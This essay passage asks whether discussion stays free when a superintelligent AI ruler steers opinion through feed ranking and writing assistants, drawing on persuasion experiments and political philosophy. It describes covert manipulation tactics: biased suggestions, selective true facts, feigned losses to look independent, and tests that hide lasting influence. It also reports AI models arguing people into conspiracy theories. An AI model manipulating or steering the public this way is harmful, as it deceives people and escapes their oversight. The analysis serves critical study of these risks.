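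Nobody yet knows why the suggestions change people's opinions. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind. That last explanation fits most easily with the shift among people who accepted none of the suggestions, because they had still read them.

The effect may not last. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, and most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within months. They also asked everyone to write about a political issue, so the assistant always had an opportunity to influence political opinions. Kalla's hidden chatbot had one only when people brought up economic policy. In everyday use, an assistant that mostly completes emails about meetings would have fewer opportunities, but it would still have one whenever somebody wrote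 about politics and so took part in public discussion.

### Agreeing with what is on offer

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people write with an opinionated assistant. They interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session, replaying it on screen and pausing to ask what each person had been thinking. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 of which used the assistant.

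People usually start writing by asking themselves what they think. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had finished a thought. The writer then read it and asked, "Do I agree with this?" Many writers kept a suggestion if they agreed with it, or if it merely didn't contradict anything, and added examples from their own lives. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

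Some writers rejected a suggestion and then wrote a reply to it, so they were still writing about the assistant's topic. One trained writer found the interruptions so irritating that he tried to type fast enough to prevent them. Most felt in full control because they could refuse or edit any suggestion. They accepted only ideas they could agree with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered.

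When the writing assistant was critical of social media, 18.6% of its suggestions and 14.5% of what people wrote were about addiction and distraction. People with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. The odds that a topic appeared in someone's essay were about four times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned addiction, about 50% would mention it after a suggestion. If we count only the words people typed themselves, the share would rise from 20% to about 29%.

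These odds probably exaggerate the assistant's influence. The assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so a person already writing about addiction would get more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and it also showed that essays followed the assistant's choice of topics. The assistant was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary writing tools may have weaker effects.

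An assistant like this could influence the citizen's pamphlet even if she agrees with every word in it. While she is explaining what the tax will do to small shops, the assistant might offer a true and well-written sentence about hospital funding. Whether she accepts it or writes two paragraphs against it, she has less room for the shops. If everyone in the country used the same assistant, people might disagree fiercely about the tax but discuss only the same few aspects of it. A ruler could then choose the question they discuss, as Frederick did for his Academy, without announcing it.

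### One curator, every channel, many years

The experiments changed only what scattered individuals saw, so a participant whose feed became less hostile still had friends whose feeds were as hostile as before. A ruler would change the friends' feeds too. Suppose a new ranking moves each person 2 points by itself, and people also move by half of the average shift among their friends. An experiment on scattered individuals would find a shift of 2 points, but using the ranking on everyone would produce a shift of 4, with 2 points from the ranking and 2 from friends. Nobody knows the real size of this extra effect, but Stray and colleagues expect it to make the effects of their rankings larger.

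Writers would also adapt, since people who want an audience learn what a platform promotes and produce more of it. Stray and colleagues think this could matter even more than the influence of friends. If the ruler consistently ranked calm discussions of hospital funding above complaints about small shops, pamphleteers would gradually stop complaining about shops. The ruler would then have little left to filter out, and anyone who inspected its rankings might find them close to an even-handed selection of what people were writing.

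It is harder to say whether the effects would grow over time. In the table of results from X, people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. This is weak evidence because the two groups differ in other ways, but it looks as if the algorithm moved people a certain distance fairly quickly and then stopped. If every seven weeks had added another 0.12 standard deviations, people would have moved by almost 0.9 in a year. Stray's experiment also found small effects after six months. Together, these results suggest that any fixed way of curating has a limit.

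Once people had got used to one selection of posts, a ruler could move on to another and adjust its writing assistant at the same time. No experiment has tried this. It might fail because some opinions are much firmer than others, which is also why neither switch on X changed anyone's party.

The X experiment also shows how an honest test could mislead people. Suppose the ruler had curated everything for ten years and critics demanded proof that this had not shaped public opinion. The ruler could switch off its curation for a random million people, wait seven weeks and publish the full results. Those people would probably think much the same as everyone else. That would happen if the curation had never influenced anyone, but also if its influence had lasted, because people would still follow the accounts, hold the opinions and write about the topics they had picked up over the decade.

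A better test would need people whom the ruler's curation had never reached. Researchers could give whole towns different curators for several years and compare them, although people talk to friends in other towns and read what those friends write. If one ruler curated for the entire world, no town would be free of its curation unless the ruler agreed to set some aside before it began.

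## Is discussion still free when its conclusions are steered?

Suppose the ruler wins approval for the tax by curating what people see and making well-placed suggestions, and nobody bans the citizen's pamphlet. The discussion was free by the legal test. Whether the citizen and her readers have lost anything important depends on what free discussion is for, and philosophers have given at least five answers: truth, self-government, the listener's own judgement, agreement by argument, and security against unchecked power. Steering can damage all five, but a ruler may respect one and violate another.

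### Truth, and knowing why it is true

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defends free discussion as the way people correct their mistakes. He argues that human judgement is unreliable, but that experience and argument can correct it. We may therefore rely on an opinion only if everyone is free to try to refute it. Even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody could question it.

This argument needs more than legal permission to speak because, as Mill adds, facts and arguments have no effect on a mind until someone brings them before it. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a sound objection to the tax exists. In an open debate, a sound objection would have a 90% chance of becoming widely known within a year, so if a year passes and nobody has heard one, the chance that one exists falls to about 9%. If the ruler's ranking instead gives a sound objection only a 5% chance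 of becoming known, a year of silence lowers the chance that one exists only to about 49%. People then learn almost nothing from the tax's survival, even though the law on pamphlets is the same.

Mill argues separately that true opinions also need to be challenged. People who never hear a true opinion challenged hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They don't know the grounds for it, and in time they forget what it means. They need to hear the objections from people who believe them and argue for them in earnest, not just from their own teachers with refutations attached. A ruler that summarized the pamphlet for its readers and added an answer would not meet this requirement.

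But Mill also says that if an important truth has no opponents, we must imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. A superintelligent ruler would be very good at inventing such arguments, so it could keep its subjects' beliefs lively and well defended while choosing what those beliefs were. Mill's argument about correcting mistakes is therefore the better protection against such a ruler. The ruler would be wrong less often than any human censor, but its subjects would still need some way of knowing that.

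### Deciding together

The American educator Alexander Meiklejohn (1948), in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government*, starts from a town meeting held to decide about roads and schools. The moderator may stop a speaker who wanders off the subject, or refuse to let twenty members of a party read out the same speech, but may not silence anyone because their view seems false or dangerous. Meiklejohn cares less about the speakers than about the listeners, who need to hear everything relevant before they vote.

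Meiklejohn's account allows curation. A ruler that ranked pamphlets so that every reader met each serious argument once would do the moderator's job. If it ranked them by which side they took, it would leave voters as badly informed as if a moderator had silenced one side.

Meiklejohn also says that self-governing people are not content to have someone else govern them wisely. He contrasts the consent of free citizens with the submission of subjects, who accept "concessions" from a ruler in return for staying quiet. Kant's bargain looks very much like this. If a superintelligent ruler holds final authority, its subjects have lost most of what Meiklejohn wanted before any steering begins. Discussion can serve his purpose only where they still decide something, as in a referendum that binds the ruler. Steering would do great harm there, because it would take away the one decision they had kept.

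### The listener's own judgement

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) that autonomous people must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe. They may rely on an expert only if they have their own reasons to trust that expert. Scanlon concluded that the state may not ban speech on the ground that listeners would come to believe something false or decide that a harmful act was worth doing.

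A ruler that steers discussion without banning anything respects this limit, yet it may take over much of the deciding that the limit was supposed to protect. How much it takes over depends on its method. Readers can still weigh a strong case for the tax if the ruler publishes one, but a writing assistant that suggests what to consider before the writer has thought of anything does part of the weighing for her. She could reasonably rely on the assistant, as she would on an expert, if she knew how it chose its suggestions. But most people in the writing experiments didn't notice that their assistant was biased.

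Scanlon, in *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, later called his theory "mistaken in important respects", though he still preferred theories based on autonomy to those based on democracy. Philosophers still use the 1972 argument, as Godfrey-Smith (2026) does to support wide tolerance of expression. The argument does not cover steering, because a rule about what the state may ban cannot protect listeners from what the state promotes. Scanlon's later work fits the problem better because it takes into account people's interest in good conditions for forming their beliefs.

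### Agreement by argument

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone must be able to raise any objection, and only the better argument may settle the matter. He distinguished speaking to reach an understanding from speaking strategically, which means using words to produce an effect on someone. People trying to reach an understanding have to be ready to change their minds.

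A ruler that has chosen its conclusion in advance isn't ready to do that. Its arguments for the tax are strategic in Habermas's sense, even if they are all sound and it makes them openly. Discussion as he understood it requires more than honesty, because the ruler must also be prepared to drop the tax if the citizen's pamphlet turns out to be right.

### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) for freedom as non-domination. In this sense, you are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, and manipulation for him includes controlling the agenda and shaping people's beliefs by non-rational means.

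By this standard, discussion is unfree even under a ruler that has never steered anyone, if the ruler could bury any pamphlet tomorrow and nobody could stop it. The citizen then writes only by its permission. She may start to soften her criticisms in case the ruler takes offence, as slaves learn to please even kind masters. She needs a check on the ruler, and its good behaviour doesn't provide one.

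### Where the purposes come apart

An absolute king could let people publish anything and stay out of the argument. His subjects could then correct each other's mistakes, which is the main purpose Mill gives for free discussion. Meiklejohn would still object because the subjects don't govern themselves, and Pettit would object because the king could close the presses whenever he liked.

Conversely, in a small town with no ruler and no powerful newspaper, everyone might hold the same correct opinion about the tax because nobody has ever questioned it. No one dominates the townspeople, and they vote on everything, but Mill would still say they don't really know what they believe.

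The case is harder if the ruler gives every citizen a brilliant private tutor. The tutor presents the arguments for and against the tax, answers questions patiently and leaves each pupil able to defend her conclusion. Scanlon's autonomous person might welcome such a tutor if she had good reasons to trust it. But if the tutor's real task is to get the tax approved, it fails Habermas's condition, because no pupil could persuade it to give up that task. And if the ruler can rewrite the tutor at will, Pettit's objection applies even to a tutor with no such task.

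These differences matter for judging a real ruler. Good results and a fair hearing for objections can satisfy someone who cares mainly about truth, but someone who cares about non-domination will want to know who could stop the ruler, which they won't learn from reading the debate.

### Marcuse's complaint and his remedy

*Repressive Tolerance*, by the German-born philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1965), is probably the earliest full statement of the view that permitted speech can be empty. Marcuse grants that anyone in the United States can get a hearing, including communists and fascists. But he argues that hearing every side helps only people who can think independently, and that American society had largely prevented people from doing so. In his view, voting, protesting and writing to senators under those conditions strengthen the existing order, because they suggest that democratic liberties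 still work.

Some of his examples would now be called curation or framing. A newspaper breaks up important information with trivial items and puts bad news where few readers will notice it. A newscaster describes the murder of civil rights workers in the tone he uses for the stock market. A magazine prints a favourable and an unfavourable report on the FBI side by side, and the favourable one probably wins because readers already admire the FBI. Definitions can also settle an argument, since people who oppose armament seem to oppose peace if "peace" includes preparing for war.

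Marcuse thinks the ordinary working of a rich society, not a conspiracy or a dictator, determines which opinions prevail before anyone debates them. He thinks competition between interest groups doesn't help much, because rising living standards and concentrated power bind all the groups to the same system.

His remedy was to stop tolerating movements that promoted armament, chauvinism or racial discrimination, or that opposed extending public services. This meant restraining the political Right and favouring the Left, and he admitted that it was "censorship, even precensorship". Biess's *Gewalt der Toleranz, Toleranz der Gewalt* quotes the historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler, who thought that hardly anyone had written more perfidiously about liberal society's tolerance.

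The liberal reply is that this remedy needs a censor whom nobody can correct. Mill had already explained that people assume infallibility when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not when they merely feel sure of an opinion. Marcuse answered that some questions have no real other side, and that anyone who has learned to think rationally is qualified to judge which ones. But he thought few people in a managed society had learned to think this way, so most would have to trust the censors' judgment. In a 1968 postscript, he conceded that his proposal presupposed the goal it was meant to achieve.

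The reply succeeds against Marcuse's remedy. He wanted to free people from one slant by giving them information slanted the other way, but people who absorb the new slant depend on whoever supplies it. The remedy would be even worse under a superintelligent ruler, because the ruler itself would be the most likely censor.

The complaint survives, though in a weaker form. The flaws in Marcuse's remedy don't disprove his diagnosis, and someone can accept the diagnosis while defending every existing liberty. He himself says that these liberties, even when they have lost their effect, are a precondition for restoring it. But he infers that Americans were indoctrinated largely from their acceptance of policies he considered irrational, and people can accept bad policies for reasons of their own. Within about three years of the essay, most Americans were telling pollsters that sending troops to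 Vietnam had been a mistake. A public as closed to change as Marcuse described should not have been able to reach that view. His account probably exaggerated how indoctrinated Americans were in 1965, but it would fit a ruler that could settle opinions in advance.

### From speech to attention

The legal scholar Tim Wu, in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), makes a similar complaint without Marcuse's politics. The First Amendment to the American constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Wu argues that judges, from the 1920s on, interpreted it for a world in which few people spoke publicly, listeners had plenty of time for them, and the main danger was that the government would punish a speaker. Now almost anyone can publish, and listeners' attention is scarce. Arresting a critic may even help her by getting her noticed, but governments can still control discussion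 by flooding it, encouraging mobs to harass critics or influencing the main platforms.

Wu traces the blind spot to the law's origins. During the First World War the American government prosecuted people who spoke against the war. It also ran a propaganda agency, the Committee on Public Information, with more than 150,000 employees. The judges who founded modern free speech law objected to the prosecutions but not to the propaganda, which Wu thinks probably had more influence on what people said. Free speech law, he writes, "waits for a pamphleteer to be arrested before it will recognize a problem", so our citizen's pamphlet would never come before a court.

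Geoffrey Stone, another legal scholar, argues in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the problems Wu describes matter only because the law has been so good at stopping censorship. If the government could still jail its critics, he argues, nobody would worry much about flooding. He also warns that officials with the power to prosecute lies would probably prosecute the ones that hurt them. He would rely mainly on the public, which he expects to cope with distortions "once those distortions are brought to their attention".

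Stone is right that the older protection is still valuable, because a pamphlet that few people read at first can find readers later if the police haven't burned it. But his trust in the public depends on somebody pointing out the distortion, and a ruler that controlled attention would decide how many people heard about it. Even hearing about it may not help, since warnings had little effect in the experiments with writing assistants and chatbots.

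Rebecca Tushnet's reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more sympathetic to Wu. She argues that a government harms its audience whenever it pretends that its own words come from somebody else, and that this should be enough to raise a free speech problem. This rule is clearer than asking courts to decide how much propaganda is too much. It would cover the false names on the posts from Zhanggong, but not a ruler that only ranked real people's posts in the order that suited it. Tushnet also worries that Wu's approach could turn everything into a free speech issue.

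### A test for steering

Marcuse judged a discussion by its conclusions, and Stone expects people to notice when something has gone wrong with it. A test shows why it is difficult to do either. Suppose people can conclude that the tax is good (A) or that it is bad (B). The evidence may support either conclusion, and the ruler may prefer either, which makes four situations. The table gives invented figures for the share of the public that ends up concluding A in each situation.

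| | Ruler prefers A | Ruler prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports A | Free: 70%. Steered: 70% | Free: 70%. Steered: 30% |
| Evidence supports B | Free: 30%. Steered: 70% | Free: 30%. Steered: 30% |

The share of people who reach a given conclusion, A, depends only on the evidence in free discussion and only on the ruler's preference in fully steered discussion. Real cases would fall in between. If the ruler's influence accounts for a quarter of the outcome and the evidence supports A, 70% of people would conclude A when the ruler agrees and 60% when it doesn't. This 10-point gap measures the steering. In a completely steered public, the gap would be 40 points.

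Free and steered discussion produce the same figures whenever the ruler prefers what the evidence supports. A citizen who sees 70% of the public approve a good tax that the ruler also wanted cannot tell which kind of discussion produced that result. To tell, she would have to know what people would have concluded if the ruler had wanted the opposite.

A long record of results would help her only if the ruler were often wrong. Suppose she starts out thinking that discussion is equally likely to be free or completely steered, and suppose the majority in a free discussion always follows the evidence. If the ruler prefers the right answer 90% of the time, a free public will agree with it 90% of the time and a steered public always will. After ten agreements in a row, she should put the probability of steering at about 74%. If the ruler prefers the right answer 99% of the time, the same ten agreements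 raise that probability only to about 53%. The ruler could also deliberately lose an occasional vote on something it didn't care about, which would make the public look independent.

Researchers can apply the test in experiments because they can choose the persuader's goal. For example, the two writing assistants that favored opposite views of social media left their users with different opinions, although everyone had the same evidence. Nobody can apply the test to a whole country, because they would have to run the country twice with a different goal for the ruler each time.

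One might object that there is no unsteered opinion to compare with. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a public has no will apart from the procedures for finding it out. A poll collects people's immediate answers to fixed questions, while a deliberative poll, which lets participants study and discuss an issue first, may get different answers. Neither simply uncovers what people wanted all along. A ruler could use this point to defend itself, saying that every procedure shapes opinion and that its own is as good as any other.

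A procedure can pass this test even if the public has been influenced, because the test is only whether the result would change if the ruler's preference did. A deliberative poll may greatly change what people think, but its organizers haven't steered the result if their wishes make no difference to it.

Deference is a harder problem. People might agree with the ruler because it is usually right, treating its opinion as evidence, as patients do with a good doctor's. Their conclusions would then follow its preferences without any manipulation. To tell deference from steering, we would have to ask whether people would stop agreeing if the ruler's advice began to turn out badly. Patients can often tell when a treatment has failed, but the ruler's subjects could tell when a policy had failed only if they got honest news of its results.

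The test also says nothing about Pettit's concern. A ruler that could steer at will but never did would produce exactly the free figures.

### What the ruler loses

A ruler that successfully steers a discussion gives up a source of information. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the tax is good, and the majority in a free discussion judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. If the public approves, the ruler should become about 86% confident. If the public objects, the ruler's confidence should fall to about 27%, and it should probably drop the tax. If it has steered people into approving, they will approve whether the tax is good or bad, so the ruler's confidence should stay at 60%.

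A ruler that forgets it influenced the result does worse. It would treat the approval as confirmation and raise its confidence from 60% to 86%, then to 96% after a second such vote. Mill noticed something like this in absolute princes, who are used to unlimited deference and usually feel completely confident of their opinions on nearly every subject.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give a reason to think that even a superintelligence might make this mistake. Developers mostly train AI on data that doesn't react to it, and then deploy it among people who do. Trivedi and colleagues think a system built this way could become extremely capable and still fail to anticipate how the world would respond to its presence. In one of their imagined cases, junior radiologists learn to read scans by studying an AI's annotations,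 while senior radiologists lose skills they no longer practise. The doctors then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Their agreement looks like independent support, even though the AI produced much of it.

This argument concerns how developers build AI now, and a ruler might be built differently. It would also have a record of everything it had shown people, so it could try to correct for its own influence. But it would need to know what they would have thought otherwise, and after years of steering there might be nobody left whose views it hadn't influenced. The example of the radiologists also suggests that if people had stopped working things out for themselves, the ruler couldn't restore their independent judgement just by ceasing to steer.

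How much the ruler would lose by steering the discussion depends on what it needed to know. It could measure hospital waiting times or shop closures directly, so it wouldn't need a public debate to learn that the tax had ruined a high street. It would find it much harder to learn whether people thought better hospitals were worth the loss of the shops. If Revel and Pénigaud are right, that question has no answer until people have had some way to work it out, and a ruler that steers the process mostly gets back its own answer. A ruler told by its founders to do what its subjects wanted would then have no reliable way to check whether it was obeying.

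### Priests, schools and newspapers

People have never formed their opinions alone. Priests told them what to believe, schools chose what they read, and newspaper owners decided what counted as news. Most people still share their parents' religion. Mill wrote that the causes which make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. This kind of influence didn't make discussion pointless, since people still argued their way to religious toleration and the abolition of slavery in societies full of preachers and partisan newspapers. Anyone who says that a superintelligent ruler would end free discussion has to explain why priests, schools and newspaper owners didn't end it.

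Part of the explanation is that newspapers, teachers and priests disagreed with each other. A reader who distrusted one newspaper could buy another, and a teacher might contradict the priest. Where one institution came close to a monopoly, as the Catholic Church did in medieval western Europe, it suppressed many dissenters. But the Church was made up of people who could change their minds, including Martin Luther, who was a monk. A superintelligent ruler could steer discussion without relying on such people.

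Burtell and Woodside (2023) add in *Artificial Influence* that humans have had thousands of years to learn how to handle each other's faults through law, social norms and markets, but very little practice with persuasive AI, which may change faster than they can adapt. Burtell and Woodside also expect automated persuasion to mislead people about what others believe. This would discourage dissenters, who often find the courage to speak up once they learn that their neighbours privately agree.

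These are mostly differences of degree. Suppose ten equally powerful newspapers split the influence that the ruler has in the table. If one of them changes sides, the share of the public concluding A moves by 4 points. With two newspapers it would move by 20, and with a single ruler it moves by 40, which is twice as large an effect but not a different kind.

People's ability to find out whether they are being steered does change at that point. As long as two powers want different things, people can compare those who live under one with those who live under the other. An English Churchman who learns about Peking discovers that his faith depends partly on where he was born, and he may then ask whether he has better reasons for it. This is roughly the comparison in the table, between people with similar evidence and different influences. Subjects of a world ruler could compare themselves mainly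 with people of the past, in books written before the ruler existed, and the ruler would choose which of those books to recommend.

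## What if the ruler steers people only towards the truth?

A defender of the ruler can accept that people may never know whether anyone is steering them, but argue that not knowing does them no harm if the ruler steers them towards the truth. Experiments support part of this defence by showing that a short conversation with an AI can weaken firmly held false beliefs. But an AI that argues for false beliefs is about as persuasive unless it is required to make accurate claims. Some objections to the ruler also have nothing to do with accuracy.

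### Somebody has to choose the order

The best case for the ruler starts from the fact that people publish far more than anyone can read, so someone or something has to decide what readers see first. Every way of deciding favours some speakers over others. On this view, it is therefore better to leave the choice to whoever knows most and means well, and a benevolent superintelligence would know far more than any editor or technology company.

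The philosopher Seth Lazar gives good reasons for accepting the first two steps. To say that a platform amplifies a post, we need a baseline for the size of its audience, and it is hard to find one. The baseline could be the average post's audience, or the audience the post would have had on its author's own website, or the audience it would have had if the platform had done nothing. But it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, since merely hosting a post gathers an audience for it.

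Showing the newest posts first spares anyone from judging what the posts say, as Lazar grants, but it isn't neutral because it rewards people who post constantly. If 990 people post once a day and ten people post 99 times each, those ten fill half the feed. Newest-first ordering also leaves readers to do all the filtering themselves, and the platform can no longer draw many people's attention to the same abuse of power. Giving readers whatever they click on isn't neutral either, because the platform has helped to form their tastes.

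Lazar compares the platforms to an authority that designs a community's whole language and can revise it at any time. Telling this authority not to interfere would be pointless, because any choice it makes is a kind of interference.

Neutrality is probably impossible, but that doesn't mean every ordering steers people. A newest-first feed would favour the same ten people whether or not the ruler wanted the tax. A ruler that orders posts by the conclusion it wants readers to reach is steering them, and the lack of a neutral alternative isn't enough to justify that.

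### Interfering for people's own good

Philosophers call this better excuse for steering people epistemic paternalism. Ahlstrom-Vij argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) that we are sometimes justified in interfering with another person's inquiry, without their consent, for the sake of their own knowledge. More freedom to inquire as we please does not always leave us better informed. Courts already act on something like this view. Judges often keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury, because jurors may give them too much weight.

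One objection is that people who want to manage others' evidence rarely know enough to do it well. This objection is weak against a superintelligent ruler, which might know enough.

The comparison with a court fails for other reasons. The rules of evidence are public and exist before the trial starts. The defence can argue about them, a higher court can overrule the judge, and the judge isn't supposed to want a particular verdict. A judge also controls what twelve people hear for only a few days or weeks, whereas a ruler that curated every channel would control what everyone heard for life, including about the ruler. Jury trials show that hiding evidence can be justified, but only under limits that such a ruler might not have.

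Some people who write about superintelligence are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence might move the public more easily towards views that people would endorse on reflection than towards arbitrary ones, because it would have better arguments for those views and people would have less reason to change their minds back. If so, steering would work best when the ruler was right. Researchers have tested a similar idea using conspiracy theories.

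### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then spent an average of 8.4 minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to change their minds by answering the evidence they had given. The others discussed a neutral topic with the model.

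In the first of two experiments, people who discussed their theory lowered their belief in it by 16.8 points more than the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. After the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers detected no recovery in belief ten days or two months later. Conversations about policy, by contrast, lost more than half their effect within a month. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their beliefs lowered their belief in it by about 6 points.

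The AI did this almost entirely with true statements. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

The main result looks sound, but the exact figures may change. In June 2026 the journal Science, which had published the study, warned readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not screen participants quite as the article said, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The researchers sent Science a corrected analysis and reported that its results were about the same size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy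 theories*.

An AI can draw on decades of rebuttals to old conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on theories that were only days old, after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points compared with people who chatted about something else. Reading a list of the known facts reduced belief less. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed the first attempt with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. Conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

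The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI had few facts to offer. It relied more than usual on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. It lowered people's belief in a plot, which was good if there was no plot. But the AI had instructions to argue against a plot before anyone could rule one out, and it would presumably have lowered belief just as well if there had been one. A ruler that argued against every rumour this way would usually be right, but it would also talk people out of believing the occasional true one.

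### Talking people into one

In a set of experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The models were allowed to make things up, except in the version that instructed them to be accurate.

| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
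|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but hardly affected its power to argue against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief by nearly 8 points, about 64% of its usual effect.

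A newer model, GPT-5.2, behaved this way without being told to be accurate. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The other models in the experiment mostly followed the instruction, so accuracy depended on how each company had built its model.

Corrections also worked. After the model without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in another conversation. Belief in the theory dropped by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

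These results suggest that truth's advantage comes mostly from rules that limit what the speaker can say. Listeners seem to have been poor at spotting false claims, as they were in the contest with expert debaters. But a speaker limited to real facts has a harder time arguing for a false conclusion, because the facts mostly favour true ones.

Truth did have two smaller advantages, both due to the listeners. When the model without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards its position, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In an experiment with mock social media posts, arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points.

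The hopeful argument is therefore partly right, but a ruler could still easily mislead people if nothing required its claims to be accurate. Mill did not expect truth to win every contest. He thought its real advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it until they did so at a time when it could survive, but a ruler that never died might prevent such a time from ever coming.

### Accurate claims that mislead

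Even a rule against false statements leaves a ruler much room to mislead people. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o had promoted a theory most accurately, almost the same as the average. An AI can string suggestive facts together and leave out the context that would explain them, and a fact-checker going line by line would find little to object to.

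Selective disclosure also worked in the formal models, where readers overlooked what a sender had withheld. A superintelligent ruler would have far more true facts to choose from than GPT-4o did.

The defender can answer that a truthful ruler has to leave people with an accurate overall impression, as well as make accurate statements. A ruler that met this higher standard would escape most of the objection. But if 200 facts bear on a tax and the citizen's readers have time for only 20, the ruler has to pick the 20 most important. Which ones are most important depends partly on whether a reader cares more about hospitals or small shops.

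### What the facts leave open

Suppose the ruler and everyone else know exactly what the tax will do. Hospital waiting times will fall by three weeks, and forty shops will close. People can still disagree about the tax, and telling them more about waiting times won't necessarily end the disagreement. The conspiracy experiments didn't address this kind of disagreement, because they concerned factual questions such as whether the moon landing happened.

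The ruler might say that questions of value have true answers too, and that it knows them. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out the old argument for rule by the knowledgeable behind this claim: political questions have true answers, only a few people know them, and those people should rule. Some democrats reply that political answers are a matter of preference, and others that political knowledge is evenly spread. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive. Most people who think slavery was wrong believe that this is more than a preference, and the claim that knowledge is evenly spread would be especially hard to defend against a superintelligence.

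The tax example needs only a weaker claim. Whether it is worth closing forty shops depends partly on how much people would miss them, and if the ruler steers people while they work that out, their answer will mostly be the ruler's own.

### What makes the ruler boss?

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues against the claim that those who know best should rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. But he calls it a fallacy to infer that these people have authority over everyone else: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour may know exactly how you should invest your savings, but that doesn't entitle him to take them and invest them for you.

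The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in a debate with Estlund that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and said he didn't mean his question rhetorically, because some bosses may have a satisfactory answer. A majority can at least say that everyone had an equal vote. A superintelligent ruler can't justify its rule by knowing more than its subjects, but it might have a satisfactory answer if they had chosen it and could remove it.

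If the ruler steers a majority into approving a tax, everybody has to pay it, including the people who read the same arguments and were not persuaded. The ruler could say that it only rearranges what people read and doesn't order anyone around, but that would be a reasonable defence only if their conclusions had no practical effect.

### An AI that governs discussion well

Lazar goes further and treats the ordering of public communication as a form of government. He imagines an advanced AI doing this job in place of companies and states. It would monitor all public communication, promote the good it does people, ensure that they share its benefits and burdens fairly, and protect them from serious harm and rights violations.

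This AI would achieve the aims of what Lazar calls communicative justice. He argues that whoever shapes public communication should treat people as moral equals and serve their interests in it, such as being heard, learning about the world and acting together. The AI would rule discussion better than any company or government has, but Lazar thinks we would still have to ask what gives it the right to rule.

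His reason is that many of the decisions have no definitive answer. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as manipulation, or about how far to favour an unpopular speaker who wants an audience over readers who would rather see something else. Someone has to decide, so it matters who does. If the AI decides, people live under terms they had no part in setting, however good those terms are. Lazar also argues that a ruler should publish its rules, apply them consistently and let people contest its decisions, because this gives them some power over it in return.

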